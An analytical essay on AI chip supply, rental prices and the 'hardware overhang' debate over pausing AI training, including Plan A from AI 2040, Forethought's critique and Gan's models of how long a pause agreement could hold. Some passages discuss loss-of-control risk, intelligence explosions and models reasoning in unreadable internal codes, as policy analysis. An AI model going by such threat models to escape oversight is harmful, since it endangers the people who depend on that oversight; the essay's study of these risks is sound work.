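Lead times may already be slowing the growth of the largest data centres. *Largest AI Data Center* (Cottier, 2026) found that the record for computing power in one data centre had doubled every seven months since August 2024. Cottier expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when the record should return to its trend. A lab can still train a model across several sites, so this need not hold back its largest models.

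AI capability growth did not slow in 2026. The best ECI score was about two months behind trend on 1 September and about five months ahead of it after a new record in November.

### More work from each chip

Chip scarcity slowed AI less than expected partly because the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6× in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6×. The first figure comes from Epoch's Inference Performance Index, which accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic speed. Memory and connections matter a great deal when a large model works through a long task. Each unit of computing power could therefore handle about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year before.

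This matters for the time-horizon model because the model depends on research compute. In an invented example, a lab has 100 units of computing power and uses half to serve customers. A year later it has 260 units and three times as much customer traffic. On the old hardware, customers would need 150 units, leaving 110 for research, 2.2 times as much as before. If each unit handles 1.8 times the traffic, customers need only about 85, and research gets 175, or 3.5 times as much. Even with that improvement, if traffic grows 4.6 times, customers need about 130 units, and research computing power grows no faster than the lab's total.

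### Did chips stand idle?

Rental prices help show whether companies were using the chips they had. A cloud company that has already paid for its chips would rather rent them out cheaply than leave them idle, so a large idle stock should push rents down. The arrival of new chips should also lower rents for older ones. Patel puts the full cost of an H100 at about $1.40 an hour over five years. He estimates that if buyers could get as many new chips as they wanted, an H100's rent would fall to about $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027.

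The next table comes from SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* and gives the middle half of prices for one-year contracts.

| Period | H100 rent per hour | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | $2.70–3.40 | $3.05 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| First quarter of 2025 | $1.80–2.10 | $1.95 |
| October 2025 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
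| April 2026 | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

Chip rents fell for more than two years, then rose by about 40% in six months, to more than twice the level Patel would expect if new chips were plentiful. Chips to rent by the hour sold out in February. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) found that half the providers it asked had no H100s left, even for an order of 64, and that customers had booked all the capacity due to open before August or September.

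Part of the rise came from higher server prices rather than demand for AI. When the memory shortage drove up component costs, server makers raised their prices by even more, and some cloud companies postponed or abandoned new clusters, which limited the supply of chips to rent.

Patel's claim that an H100 is worth more than it was three years ago refers to what the chip can earn, since a newer model produces more and better answers on the same chip. The claim is sometimes taken to be about rent, which was about a fifth lower in April 2026 than in the first half of 2023.

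Later figures are closer to those of 2023 but measure different things. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reported an H100 rental price of $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22% in a month, with large swings along the way. In mid-October, transactions averaged $2.74 on one index, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One-year contracts had cost $2.65 to $3.30 in the second half of 2023. Customers were therefore paying no more for H100s than three years before, although they were paying much more than one year before.

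In November, Sing Tao Daily's *英偉達股價腰斬 舊款芯片租金反升六成* (2026) reported that H100 rents had risen nearly 60% over the previous year, while Nvidia's shares had lost almost half their value since October. Some analysts attributed the increase in rents to tighter credit, it said. If they are right, the increase would partly reflect the investor caution that Epoch predicted, because companies that cannot borrow to buy new chips have to rent old ones.

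*Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, an undated report from The Information, also describes a sudden surplus of unsold servers. The falling rents do not contradict the other figures, because rents can fall for a few weeks and still be far higher than a year earlier, but together with the surplus they could be an early sign that the shortage is easing.

Chip rents suggest that companies kept their chips busy for most of 2026, but they don't show what companies used them for. Owners could switch chips from answering customers' questions to training, so high rents are poor evidence against a hardware overhang.

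### The slack that AI drew on

The software engineer and writer Steve Newman thinks the easy growth in chip supply is coming to an end. In *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), published in May in his newsletter Second Thoughts, he argues that AI took off so fast after 2022 because much of what it needed already existed. Chip makers were producing close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch their factories to AI chips. Large amounts of text were already digital, and most office work took place on computers.

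Newman calls this an overhang, but he means factories and data that companies could turn to AI, whereas a hardware overhang consists of finished chips. He expects AI to take most of the world's advanced chip production by 2030, after which computing power could no longer grow at its current rate. Memory could run short sooner. He cites an analyst who expects AI to use more than half of all DRAM in 2026 and 69% in 2027. Gartner's study put servers of all kinds at 38% of memory bits in 2026, so the analyst may have been counting revenue rather than bits.

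His figure of 1,000-fold growth in the world's AI computing capacity since the beginning of 2022 is too high. At the 3.3× a year that Epoch AI estimates, capacity would have grown less than 200-fold by May 2026. He may have used a chart that counts only chips sold since 2022 and so starts close to zero.

Newman's main point fits the evidence for memory better than for logic. Memory makers have already shifted a lot of supply away from phones and PCs, but AI chips will probably not need all the world's EUV machines before about 2029. Newman says only that the overhang may "peter out over the next few years". He thinks the shortage may slow AI progress but will not stop it, because companies are building new fabs, better methods get more out of each chip, and AI systems may start to speed up the research.

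### The part still to come

Epoch's forecast of an early slowdown in investment was wrong, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. An observer who took it as a sign that models would improve more slowly in 2026 would have been wrong too. The longer-term forecast cannot be judged yet, because its biggest delays fall later. A company that decided in 2025 to build a leading-edge fab would get useful output from it in 2029 or 2030. The time-horizon model also includes no slowdown in computing power before about 2028.

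Several other limits fall in the same years. OpenAI and Anthropic could have about 40% of the world's AI computing power by the middle of 2028 if theirs keeps growing a third faster than the world total. One more doubling would bring their share to about 80%, leaving little room for further gains. Epoch's 90% interval for OpenAI's computing power at the end of 2025 ran from 1.3 to 2.2 million H100-equivalents, too wide to reveal the 10% difference that lead times should have made in the first year. By the middle of 2028 the difference should be nearly twofold, which estimates of similar precision would be able to detect.

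## Would a pause in training let chips pile up?

Governments could stop AI companies from training larger models without limiting chip production. Opponents of such a pause warn that chips would accumulate during it, and that AI companies would use them all at once when it ended, causing a sudden jump in capability. They call this a hardware overhang. The term is older than the debate about pauses, and writers have used it in three senses, only one of which involves a pause.

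### Software that arrives late

*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarises a conference talk that Sandberg and Carl Shulman had just given about a popular forecast. According to the forecast, computers as powerful as a human brain would be cheap by about 2040, AI of human ability would follow within 30 years, and that AI would then improve itself very quickly, in an "intelligence explosion". *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) attributes versions of this forecast, with human-level AI arriving before 2060, to several well-known researchers.

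Critics mostly attacked the middle step, because people can have fast hardware without knowing how to write the software. Sandberg noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 without a matching improvement in AI. Hardware might therefore exceed the brain's computing power long before anyone knew how to use it.

If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, with little room for a second copy. If software is the limit, computers will have kept improving before the software is ready, and the builders can run many copies at once, or a faster version. Sandberg called this spare capacity a hardware overhang. For example, if computing power doubles every two years and the software arrives ten years after the first computer that could have run it, the builders can run 32 copies on the first day.

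Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed, arguing that by the time someone had designed the software, there might be enough hardware to run AIs much faster than human thought. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 27* summarise his view that faster hardware progress would probably mean a larger overhang, leaving less time to respond and giving small, less careful projects a better chance.

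Another discussion in that reading group, *Superintelligence 6*, contains a good objection. If hardware is cheap and can partly replace good software, developers should be using a lot of it before they reach human-level AI. AI development has since fit this objection better than the original picture, because companies bought enormous numbers of chips while their models were still weak.

This kind of overhang concerns copies of a finished model, as defined in *Hardware overhang* (2018) by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. It can arise without a pause. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that once a company has trained a model, the chips that trained it are free to run many copies. A commenter on a later AI Impacts post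 guessed that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 10,000 chips and could run it on eight, in which case the training chips could run about 1,250 copies.

### Money that companies had not spent

By 2020 the term had gained a second meaning. OpenAI had just published GPT-3, a language model that cost an estimated $5 million in computing power and perhaps $10 million in staff time. In a July 2020 forum post, *Are we in an AI overhang?*, Andy Jones compared these sums with the budgets of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on capital investment. Any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger, so Jones worried that AI was about to improve very quickly.

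Jones also checked whether there were enough chips. Training GPT-3 within a year took about $5 million worth of Nvidia's V100 chips, roughly 1% of what Nvidia sold to data centres in a quarter. A model 100 times larger would have taken a whole quarter's sales. Several companies trying this at once could have used up the supply, and Nvidia would have struggled to raise production within months. Jones later thought that a 100-fold increase within 18 months was very unlikely. Companies' reluctance to spend caused this overhang, but chip supply limited how fast anyone could use up the overhang.

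Much of that gap has since closed. OpenAI's 2026 computing budget, about $50 billion, is larger than the combined research and capital budgets Jones gave for any one of those companies.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, used the term "compute overhang" in a February 2023 blog post, which the forum thread *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* quotes and discusses. He wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, could arrive soon or much later, and that the takeoff from the first AGI to much stronger systems could be slow or fast. He and many of his colleagues thought an early arrival and a slow takeoff were the safest combination, partly because an early arrival made for a "slower takeoff due to less of a compute overhang".

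Altman did not define "overhang". One reader objected that if AGI came soon, companies would still be spending far less than they could, so the overhang would be large. Another took him to mean that if everyone stopped work for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster or even a laptop. Altman's reasoning makes sense only on the second reading.

The Obsolete newsletter article *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy* accused Altman of contradicting himself, since he was also trying to expand the world's chip supply. In a forum thread about the article, its author later added that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in computing deals in 2025. The criticism is fair if overhang means spare hardware waiting for the first AGI, because more chips make that worse. It is weaker if overhang means chips piling up during a pause, because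 chips do not pile up when companies use them for training as soon as they arrive.

In March 2023, *Taboo compute overhang* pointed out that researchers had no agreed definition of "compute overhang". When its author asked friends what the term meant, the most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already existed. The post suggested a more useful definition, how far companies could quickly scale up the largest training runs, but concluded that people should probably avoid the term or define it each time.

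### The argument against a pause

Later that month, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Overhang then became a standard objection to a pause. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) had already listed it among the factors that could make a delay more dangerous. The main essay against a pause, *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), argued that capabilities normally rise gradually, which gives safety researchers time to study each generation of models, and that a pause would eventually end and release a burst of progress.

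One critic called this a straw man and thought hardly anyone was asking for a temporary pause alone. The critic wanted governments to start monitoring computing power and to make clear that existing laws applied to AI.

Most people in the debate understood a pause as a ban on training runs above some amount of computing power, with smaller runs and the use of existing models still allowed. For a pause of that kind, the argument has four premises:

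1. During the pause, chip makers keep adding computing power at about the usual rate.
2. The pause ends suddenly and completely.
3. AI companies can quickly turn the accumulated chips into much stronger models.
4. A burst of progress after a pause is more dangerous than the same progress spread over the whole period.

Conclusion: a pause does more harm than good, or at least less good than it seems to.

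*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post written in August 2023 and published in May 2024, points out that the two versions of the conclusion are quite different. If a pause is only less helpful than it seems, it may still be worth having.

### Three years in numbers

If the compute stock grew 2.5× a year throughout a three-year pause, the recent rate for new chips, it would end up

2.5³ ≈ 15.6 times larger

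If companies bought fewer chips because they could not train larger models, and growth fell to 1.5× a year, the stock would end up

1.5³ ≈ 3.4 times larger

At the normal rate, the stock would grow that much in about 16 months:

12 × ln 3.4 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 16 months

Weaker demand would therefore shrink the pile by more than half, measured in months of growth. The six-month pause proposed in the open letter would have allowed an increase of at most about 1.6×.

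Many of these chips would be used to answer users' questions. They would still count towards the overhang because companies could move them to a large training run once the pause ended.

Better methods could add to the jump. Suppose methods normally improve by a factor of 3 each year, so that effective training compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) normally grows 7.5× a year. The table shows how much effective training compute would grow during a three-year pause, and how many months of normal growth that equals. At half pace, methods improve by a factor of √3 a year.

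| Better methods during the pause | Chips grow 2.5× a year | Chips grow 1.5× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Full pace (27×) | 422×, 36 months | 91×, 27 months |
| Half pace (5.2×) | 81×, 26 months | 18×, 17 months |
| None | 15.6×, 16 months | 3.4×, 7 months |

Only the top left case puts companies back where they would have been without a pause. In the bottom right case they are still 29 months behind.

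A ban on large runs would leave a good deal of research untouched. By Barnett's count, about half of past advances in pretraining would have survived even a strict cap on computing power. Companies could also give researchers the chips that they would otherwise have used for large runs. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula from economics to show how much that might help:

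research output = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

K is the computing power available for research and L is the amount of research labour. ρ sets how easily one can replace the other, and when it is negative, a shortage of either limits output. With ρ = −0.2 and K fixed at 1, output can never exceed 32, however much labour is added. If K grows 15.6-fold, so does that limit. A growing chip supply would therefore help companies find better methods during the pause as well as train larger models after it. If chip growth slowed, progress on methods would probably slow too, so the most likely cases lie between the top left and the bottom right of the table.

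AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023) argues that companies probably could not make up for smaller training runs by working harder on methods. Researchers cannot easily switch between scaling up runs and improving methods, and some methods help only in large models.

Up to 2025, each doubling of research compute went with a gain of roughly five points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At that rate, a 15.6-fold increase would add about 20 points and a 3.4-fold increase about 9. For comparison, o1 and o1-mini together raised the record by 12.7 points in 2024. But the past gains came partly from methods that researchers found with the extra chips, so a company that had only the chips would gain less.

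### Would the factories keep going?

Chip production would respond slowly at first, because manufacturers would finish the chips already on their lines, take delivery of the machines they had ordered, and keep their completed fabs running. If the chip stock grew 2.5× in the first year of a three-year pause and 1.5× in each of the next two, it would reach 5.6 times its original size, which would normally take about 23 months. A one-year pause would end before manufacturers had adjusted much, so the stock would grow by nearly the normal 2.5×.

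The more strongly chip supply responds to price, the fewer chips would pile up during a pause. If a pause lowered chip prices by 30%, the invented chip maker, whose supply elasticity is 0.1 after three months and 1.2 after two years, would produce 3% less than normal after three months and 36% less after two years. Real elasticities vary widely, from almost zero within a year for memory to much higher for packaging. Part of the response can take years to appear, as when memory makers' investment cuts in 2023 left them short of cleanrooms in 2025.

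However, a ban on large training runs might not reduce demand for chips much, because a company like OpenAI uses most of its chips to serve customers and run experiments. If final training runs take 10% of a company's chips (an invented figure), a ban directly removes only that 10% of its demand. Companies would also keep finding new uses for their existing models, and cheaper chips would encourage this. If that use grew fast enough, chip makers would have as much reason to build new fabs as before, and building them would make the pile larger.

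Over three years, demand would probably still weaken, because companies buy many of their chips in the hope of better models. Older chips would also stop gaining value from each new model that runs on them.

The August 2023 post went further and argued that a pause would reduce demand for every input to AI progress, leading to less research into better chips, fewer new factories and data centres, and fewer people entering the field. Its author took the chip shortage at the time as very strong evidence that a sharp jump would not follow a pause.

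A commenter replied that a shortage pointed the other way. In the commenter's example, Nvidia brings out three new generations of chips during a three-year pause, each four times better than the last, so that a dollar buys 64 times as much computing power. Methods improve by the same factor, and companies double their spending each year:

64 × 64 × 2³ ≈ 33,000

This estimate is much too high. Its fourfold gain came from comparing how fast two graphics cards run existing models, but the step from Nvidia's A100 to its H100 gave buyers only about a quarter more computing power per dollar. The chip and spending factors imply 512 times as much computing power in three years, while the recent trend, which already includes rising budgets, implies 15.6 times as much. Using the trend lowers the total gain to about 1,000×, and most of that comes from assuming that methods improve 4× a year throughout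 the pause.

The post's author answered that chip makers had run short during a boom because they were cautious, and would be even more cautious if their largest customers stopped scaling up. The commenter thought the shortage might instead reflect physical limits on how fast anyone can build and Nvidia's power to keep supply low. The record since then supports both views. TSMC still expands cautiously, and a memory fab takes years to build however confident its owner is.

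A shortage makes chips more likely to pile up in the first year or so of a pause. If customers want 100 units of packaging and get 80, roughly the shortfall reported in June 2026, a pause that cuts demand to 90 still leaves every packaging line full. Output drops only if demand falls below 80.

The commenter also argued that Nvidia would keep improving its chips because it sells them to video-game players. This argument is weaker than it was in 2023 because AI chips now use nearly all of the world's high-bandwidth memory. During a long pause, the factories that make this memory would depend almost entirely on demand from people using existing AI models.

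### Where the first jump would come from

New chips alone could not produce a sudden jump after a pause, because a supply that grows 2.5× a year grows only about 8% a month. For a sudden jump, companies would have to take chips away from other work.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power before a three-year pause and uses half for research, including training. If its computing power grows 2.5× a year, it has about 1,560 units when the pause ends. Because it could not train larger models, it uses 90% of its compute to serve customers, which leaves 156 units for research. Moving another 156 units to research would double its research compute and cut its service to customers by about 11%. Returning to an even split would mean moving about 625 units, which would raise research compute fivefold but cut service by 44%.

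Moving chips from customers to research might take weeks, while a fivefold increase from new chips would take 21 months. But customers' payments help cover the company's bills, so it would probably stop well short of an even split. If demand is weaker, the company has only about 340 units after three years and uses 34 of them for research, fewer than before the pause, so it would have to move some chips just to get back to its old level.

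Chips that serve customers may also be spread over many sites, without the fast connections that a single large training run needs. Some may be poorly suited to training, like the Huawei chips that DeepSeek plans to install only for running models. Training and testing would still take their usual time, so the first much stronger model would probably appear at least half a year after the pause ended, unless companies had prepared a run in advance.

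AI Impacts also doubts that companies could catch up fully, because they learn from each run. A training run of 10²⁸ operations should go better for a company that did one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, and a pause would remove that intermediate step. Better models also lead to further progress by bringing in revenue, investment, talented staff and useful data, and by speeding up research. AI Impacts expects the outcome to fall between two simple models, one in which companies jump back to the level they would have reached anyway and one in which they resume at the old speed, so that a three-year pause sets them back three years.

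Outside observers could foresee the jump from this kind of overhang more easily than most jumps of recent years. They could estimate the overhang's size from chip sales and, if the pause had a fixed end date, would know roughly when to expect the first large training runs. They would not know how many chips each company would shift from serving customers to training.

### Looking for overhangs in other technologies

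In December 2023, Jeffrey Heninger, who worked for the same research group, looked for past cases where an outside event, such as a war or a law, stopped progress in a technology while one of its main inputs kept improving, and where progress then quickly returned to its old trend. He went through several hundred graphs from a database of 135 technologies and from 21 case studies of technological progress.

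The closest match was the land speed record. Nobody broke it between 1939 and 1947, and it hardly improved until 1963. The Second World War had turned industry to other work, but engineers kept improving engines and developed the jet. Private buyers could not easily get jet engines until after 1958. A jet-powered car first broke the record in 1963. The record then rose extremely quickly for two years, but it did not quite reach its old trend before progress stopped again. Heninger thought someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more, since even the most expensive attempts cost only tens of millions of dollars.

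Fibre-optic cables and particle accelerators also went through slow periods followed by rapid catching up, but for technical reasons. One generation of cables, for example, needed three design changes at once. A technology can jump after engineers solve a difficult problem, which is closer to what happened with o1 than to what would happen after a legal pause.

Heninger also considered Prohibition, the US ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Industry in general improved greatly in those years, so alcohol could have suddenly become cheaper when the ban ended. He found no usable price data, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which does not suggest a large fall in cost. He noted that people do not expect overhangs in other fields. Supporters of nuclear power, for example, think lighter regulation could bring construction costs back to 1960s levels, but they do not expect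 costs to drop at once to where the 1960s trend would have put them by now.

He concluded that technologies do not typically develop an overhang when something external forces a pause. The evidence for this is limited because, although there are several hundred graphs, few of the technologies they cover ever went through such a pause.

A commenter proposed warships as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty limited battleships between the world wars, and the United States then rapidly built aircraft carriers, raising its carrier strength about eightfold by the commenter's count. Heninger found a similar pattern in tonnage data for the US navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. He then learned that the data were wrong by a factor of ten in places and stopped relying on them. Another commenter objected that the US would have built many ships in a war with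 Japan even without the treaty. That makes the carriers an example of supply responding to a surge in demand, and the response took years even in wartime.

Other commenters argued that AI differs from these technologies because computing power is its main bottleneck. AI training can spread over almost any number of chips, and researchers have often set records by running their programs on better hardware. If they are right, extra chips should improve AI more directly than better engines made cars faster.

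This objection has some force, but it also weakens the premise that chip makers would carry on as usual during a pause. Racing cars used almost none of the world's jet engines, so a pause in record attempts had no effect on engine makers. But as AI relies more on special chips, the makers of those chips become more dependent on AI, and a long pause would reduce their investment. Computing power is also not the only bottleneck, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

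### How a pause would end

Heninger doubts that a pause would end suddenly. The coalition that won a temporary ban would still exist when the ban was due to expire, and governments rarely lift a ban without leaving some restrictions behind. In 1974 the US National Academy of Sciences called for a temporary halt to experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Strict guidelines replaced the halt a year later. Authorities have since relaxed some of them, but the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

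AI Impacts thinks a sudden end to a pause is plausible but far from inevitable. A law might expire, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it because it is alarmed by a foreign rival's progress. AI Impacts suggests lawmakers could avoid the problem by raising the limit on training runs gradually. If the limit doubled every six months, companies would need about two years to scale their runs up 15.6-fold.

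The number of chips that pile up also depends on whether companies expect the pause to end. If the law sets an end date that people believe, companies have a reason to keep ordering chips so that they are ready when training resumes. If they expect the ban to be renewed, they order less and investors move their money elsewhere. The overhang argument is therefore strongest for a short pause with a firm end date, though a short pause also gives the pile the least time to grow. A long pause would allow a larger pile, but only if buyers remained confident that it would end.

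### Whether a burst would be worse

The last premise is that a burst of progress is worse than steady progress. The 2024 post illustrates this with ten imaginary steps, over which AI either gains one point at each step or gains nothing for nine steps and then ten points at once. Steady progress gives researchers more time to study strong models, which matters a lot if most useful safety work needs such models.

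According to the post, a three-year pause also directly delays any dangerous AI that would otherwise have arrived within those three years, whatever happens afterwards. The harm from an overhang would have to outweigh that gain. It could do so only if companies put all the accumulated chips to use within months, because a year or two of catching up would give researchers about as much time with strong models as they would have had without the pause.

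McAleese's figures can be used to estimate how much the overhang would have to raise the risk to make a pause harmful. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe, one that ends or permanently cripples humanity, at about 50% if superintelligent AI had arrived in 2022. He guessed that each year of safety research would lower it by about one percentage point. A three-year pause would then lower the risk by three points, so it would be harmful only if the overhang raised the risk by more than that. McAleese calls his estimates very uncertain, and they assume that safety research advances at a steady rate. Opponents of a pause would expect the research to slow down without new models to study, in which case a smaller increase in risk from the overhang would be enough to make the pause harmful.

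## Plan A, 2026: pausing software while chip building continues

Plan A would deliberately let chips accumulate during a pause, an outcome the overhang argument treats as an unwanted side effect. Plan A is the scenario in *AI 2040*, which Daniel Kokotajlo's team of forecasters at the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040.

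### What the governments would agree

The two governments make their deal in 2029 and, from about 2030, hold back software progress, meaning better methods, while factories keep producing AI chips. Models still improve, mostly because developers train them with more computing power. In 2035, when the best models match top human experts, the governments halt development for five years. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and developers may train only in audited clusters.

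In a podcast summary, Rodriguez and Cox describe the deal as a ban on runaway intelligence explosions. An intelligence explosion is a surge in research that could run entirely on existing chips, so limiting chip production would not be enough to prevent one.

Plan A gives two main reasons for preferring gains from hardware over gains from software. First, new methods are information that can leak to a secret project, whereas inspectors can find and count chips. Second, plentiful computing power lets developers choose safer but less efficient designs, such as a very large model that reasons in readable text instead of a smaller one that reasons in internal codes nobody can follow.

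Companies could still look for new methods under Plan A, but they would have to publish any they found. An international consortium would then decide which were too dangerous to use.

### The dry-tinder objection

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* likens the growing stock of chips to flammable material that people stack inside a city while a fire waits outside the gates. If the deal collapsed, the research surge would start with far more computing power than it would have had in 2030. Forethought's estimate of how much faster it would run is

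speed-up = 5 ^ (number of tenfold increases in compute)

In the scenario, total compute grows about 100× by 2033 and another 100× by 2040. At five times faster per tenfold increase in compute, the surge would run 5² = 25 times faster in 2033 and 5⁴ ≈ 600 times faster in 2040. A surge that would otherwise have lasted a year would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

All of these inputs are assumed or estimated. The scenario assumes that the stock of compute grows about 5× a year from 2030 to 2033 and then 1.3× to 2× a year until 2040. The fivefold speed-up is the AI Futures Project's estimate for an event nobody has observed. Forethought chose the one-year surge as an example and used the middle of the range for growth after 2033. The speed-up by 2040 would be about 240× at the low end of that range and about 1,600× at the high end.

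The 2033 figure is also sensitive to the early growth rate, which is well above what Epoch AI has measured. The next table keeps the fivefold rule and changes only compute growth from 2030 to 2033.

| Growth of compute | Increase over three years | Speed-up | Length of a one-year surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A, 5× a year | about 100× | 25× | 15 days |
| Recent growth of the total stock, 3.3× a year | 36× | 12× | 30 days |
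| Recent growth of new capacity, 2.5× a year | 16× | 7× | 53 days |

Even at the slowest rate, the surge would be much faster than without the plan. The 2040 figure is less reliable, because it assumes the same fivefold gain four times in a row. Some experiments have to wait for the results of others, and beyond some point more chips will not shorten them.

Unused software would add to the danger. By 2040 there could be a long public list of powerful methods that the consortium had banned, and a government that broke the deal could adopt them all at once. More countries and companies would also have enough chips to try this. Forethought puts the split of compute before the deal at 80% for the US, 8% for China and 12% for everyone else. Under the plan, the 2040 split is 35%, 20% and 45%.

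How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would be without Plan A. If a research surge would almost certainly end in disaster anyway, making it faster does little extra harm. But if a chip shortage would have prevented the surge, Plan A could create a danger that would not otherwise exist.

Plan A addresses this by relying on verification to catch violations quickly and on deterrence to discourage them. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat, because doing so would also badly damage its own economy. Forethought still considers the plan's basic logic sound.

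### Freezing chips instead

Forethought leans towards the opposite approach, in which governments ban new data centres and fabs but let software improve slowly. The stock of chips would stop growing, so a broken deal would be less dangerous. The main drawbacks are the ones Plan A is meant to avoid, namely less readable models and methods that leak to secret projects. Governments could reduce the leaks by favouring methods that work only on very large clusters.

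Forethought is unsure which approach is safer overall. Its case for starting with a chip freeze is that governments could later reverse it by allowing new construction. If they began with Plan A and then found that verification failed, they would have to destroy data centres and fabs worth enormous sums.

The chip industry's lead times weaken this argument. The industry would have lost suppliers and skilled workers during the freeze, and a new leading-edge fab takes four to five years to build, so a government that changed its mind in 2033 might not get many more chips before 2038. Forethought acknowledges only that the switch would take a while.

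In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, drafted an international agreement that would restrict the use of chips directly. A coalition led by the US and China would track AI chips, cap the size of training runs and restrict research that leads towards superintelligence. Plan A depends on larger training runs for most of its progress, while the 2025 agreement would forbid them until development could proceed safely.

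But tracking chips does not limit their number, so the stock could also keep growing under the 2025 agreement. The agreement's restrictions on research would leave a government that broke the deal with fewer new methods ready to use.

### How long an agreement could hold

In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), the economist Li Gan calculates how a growing chip stock could undermine a pause. In Gan's model, two countries, one six months behind the other, agree to stop improving their AI systems. Either could secretly resume, so the agreement holds only while the other would have time to find out and respond.

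The follower improves in two ways:

monthly progress = own research + 10.6% of the remaining gap

The second term represents what the follower learns from the leader's work. It shrinks as the follower gets closer, so the follower needs 12 months, not six, to catch a leader that has stopped. Gan assumes that the follower's compute doubles every six months and that its research speed rises with the square root of compute, so its research speed doubles every year. A follower that breaks the agreement later therefore catches up sooner, even though the gap between the two countries has not changed.

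To find out when the agreement fails, Gan gives each government three payoffs in arbitrary units. It gets 2.5 if both sides comply, 1.0 if both race, and 3.2 if it cheats and the other side does not respond in time. Let m be the average number of times a month that monitoring would expose a cheat, and w the number of months in which a response would still help. The chance of escaping detection for that long is e^(−mw), so cheating does not pay if

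3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2 ÷ 1.5) ≈ 0.383. Monitoring is expensive, though. Each unit of m costs a government 27, and complying gains it only 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5, so it will pay for an m of at most 1.5 ÷ 27 ≈ 0.056. The agreement can therefore hold only if

w ≥ 0.383 ÷ 0.056 ≈ 6.9 months

The follower's catch-up time sets w.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (m) | Can the agreement hold? |
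|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | no |

The catch-up time drops below 6.9 months at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could hold until month 31.8, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not start. Gan chose the payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration, so month 18.9 is not a forecast. Those choices do not affect the general result that the time to respond shrinks as the chip stock grows.

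Compute that doubles every six months grows 4× a year, faster than Epoch AI's estimates for the world. Slower growth lets the agreement last longer. In Gan's example it fails once the follower's research capacity has roughly tripled, which gives a rule of thumb:

last month ≈ 26.2 ÷ ln(yearly growth factor of compute)

| Growth of compute | Last month the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| 4× a year (Gan) | 18.9 |
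| 3.3× a year (total stock) | about 22 |
| 2.5× a year (new capacity) | about 29 |
| 1.6× a year (Plan A after 2033) | about 57 |

The rule exaggerates the effect of a change in growth. For compute that doubles every three months, it gives month 9.5, while Gan's full calculation gives month 10.9. The last three dates are therefore probably somewhat late. Even so, at the growth Plan A assumes for its final years, the agreement could last through most of the planned five-year halt.

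Plan A would also make the US and China more alike, which would undermine the plan. In Gan's model, a follower with half the leader's compute catches up in six months even if it learns nothing from the leader. Six months is already too short for an agreement at the baseline monitoring cost. Under Plan A, China would have more than half as much compute as the US by 2040, and its developers would have access to all published methods.

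Gan's result also depends on a temporary lead being valuable in itself. In the example, a leader that waited out a three-year pause while the follower cheated would lose its lead, but it would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, because its research would be much faster once it restarted. If only that final milestone mattered, a follower would have little reason to cheat.

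### When a pause lowers the risk

A growing chip stock can also make a pause safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a single lab that pauses for a year during a research surge. The surge starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when AI surpasses top experts at virtually every task. At full speed, the surge takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. Both figures are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median risk estimates of only 5% to 10%, though for a less specific question.

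Gan distinguishes two sources of danger. Keeping a model of a given ability in use adds danger every month. Training a stronger model, whose properties nobody knows yet, adds danger that depends on how far capability advances.

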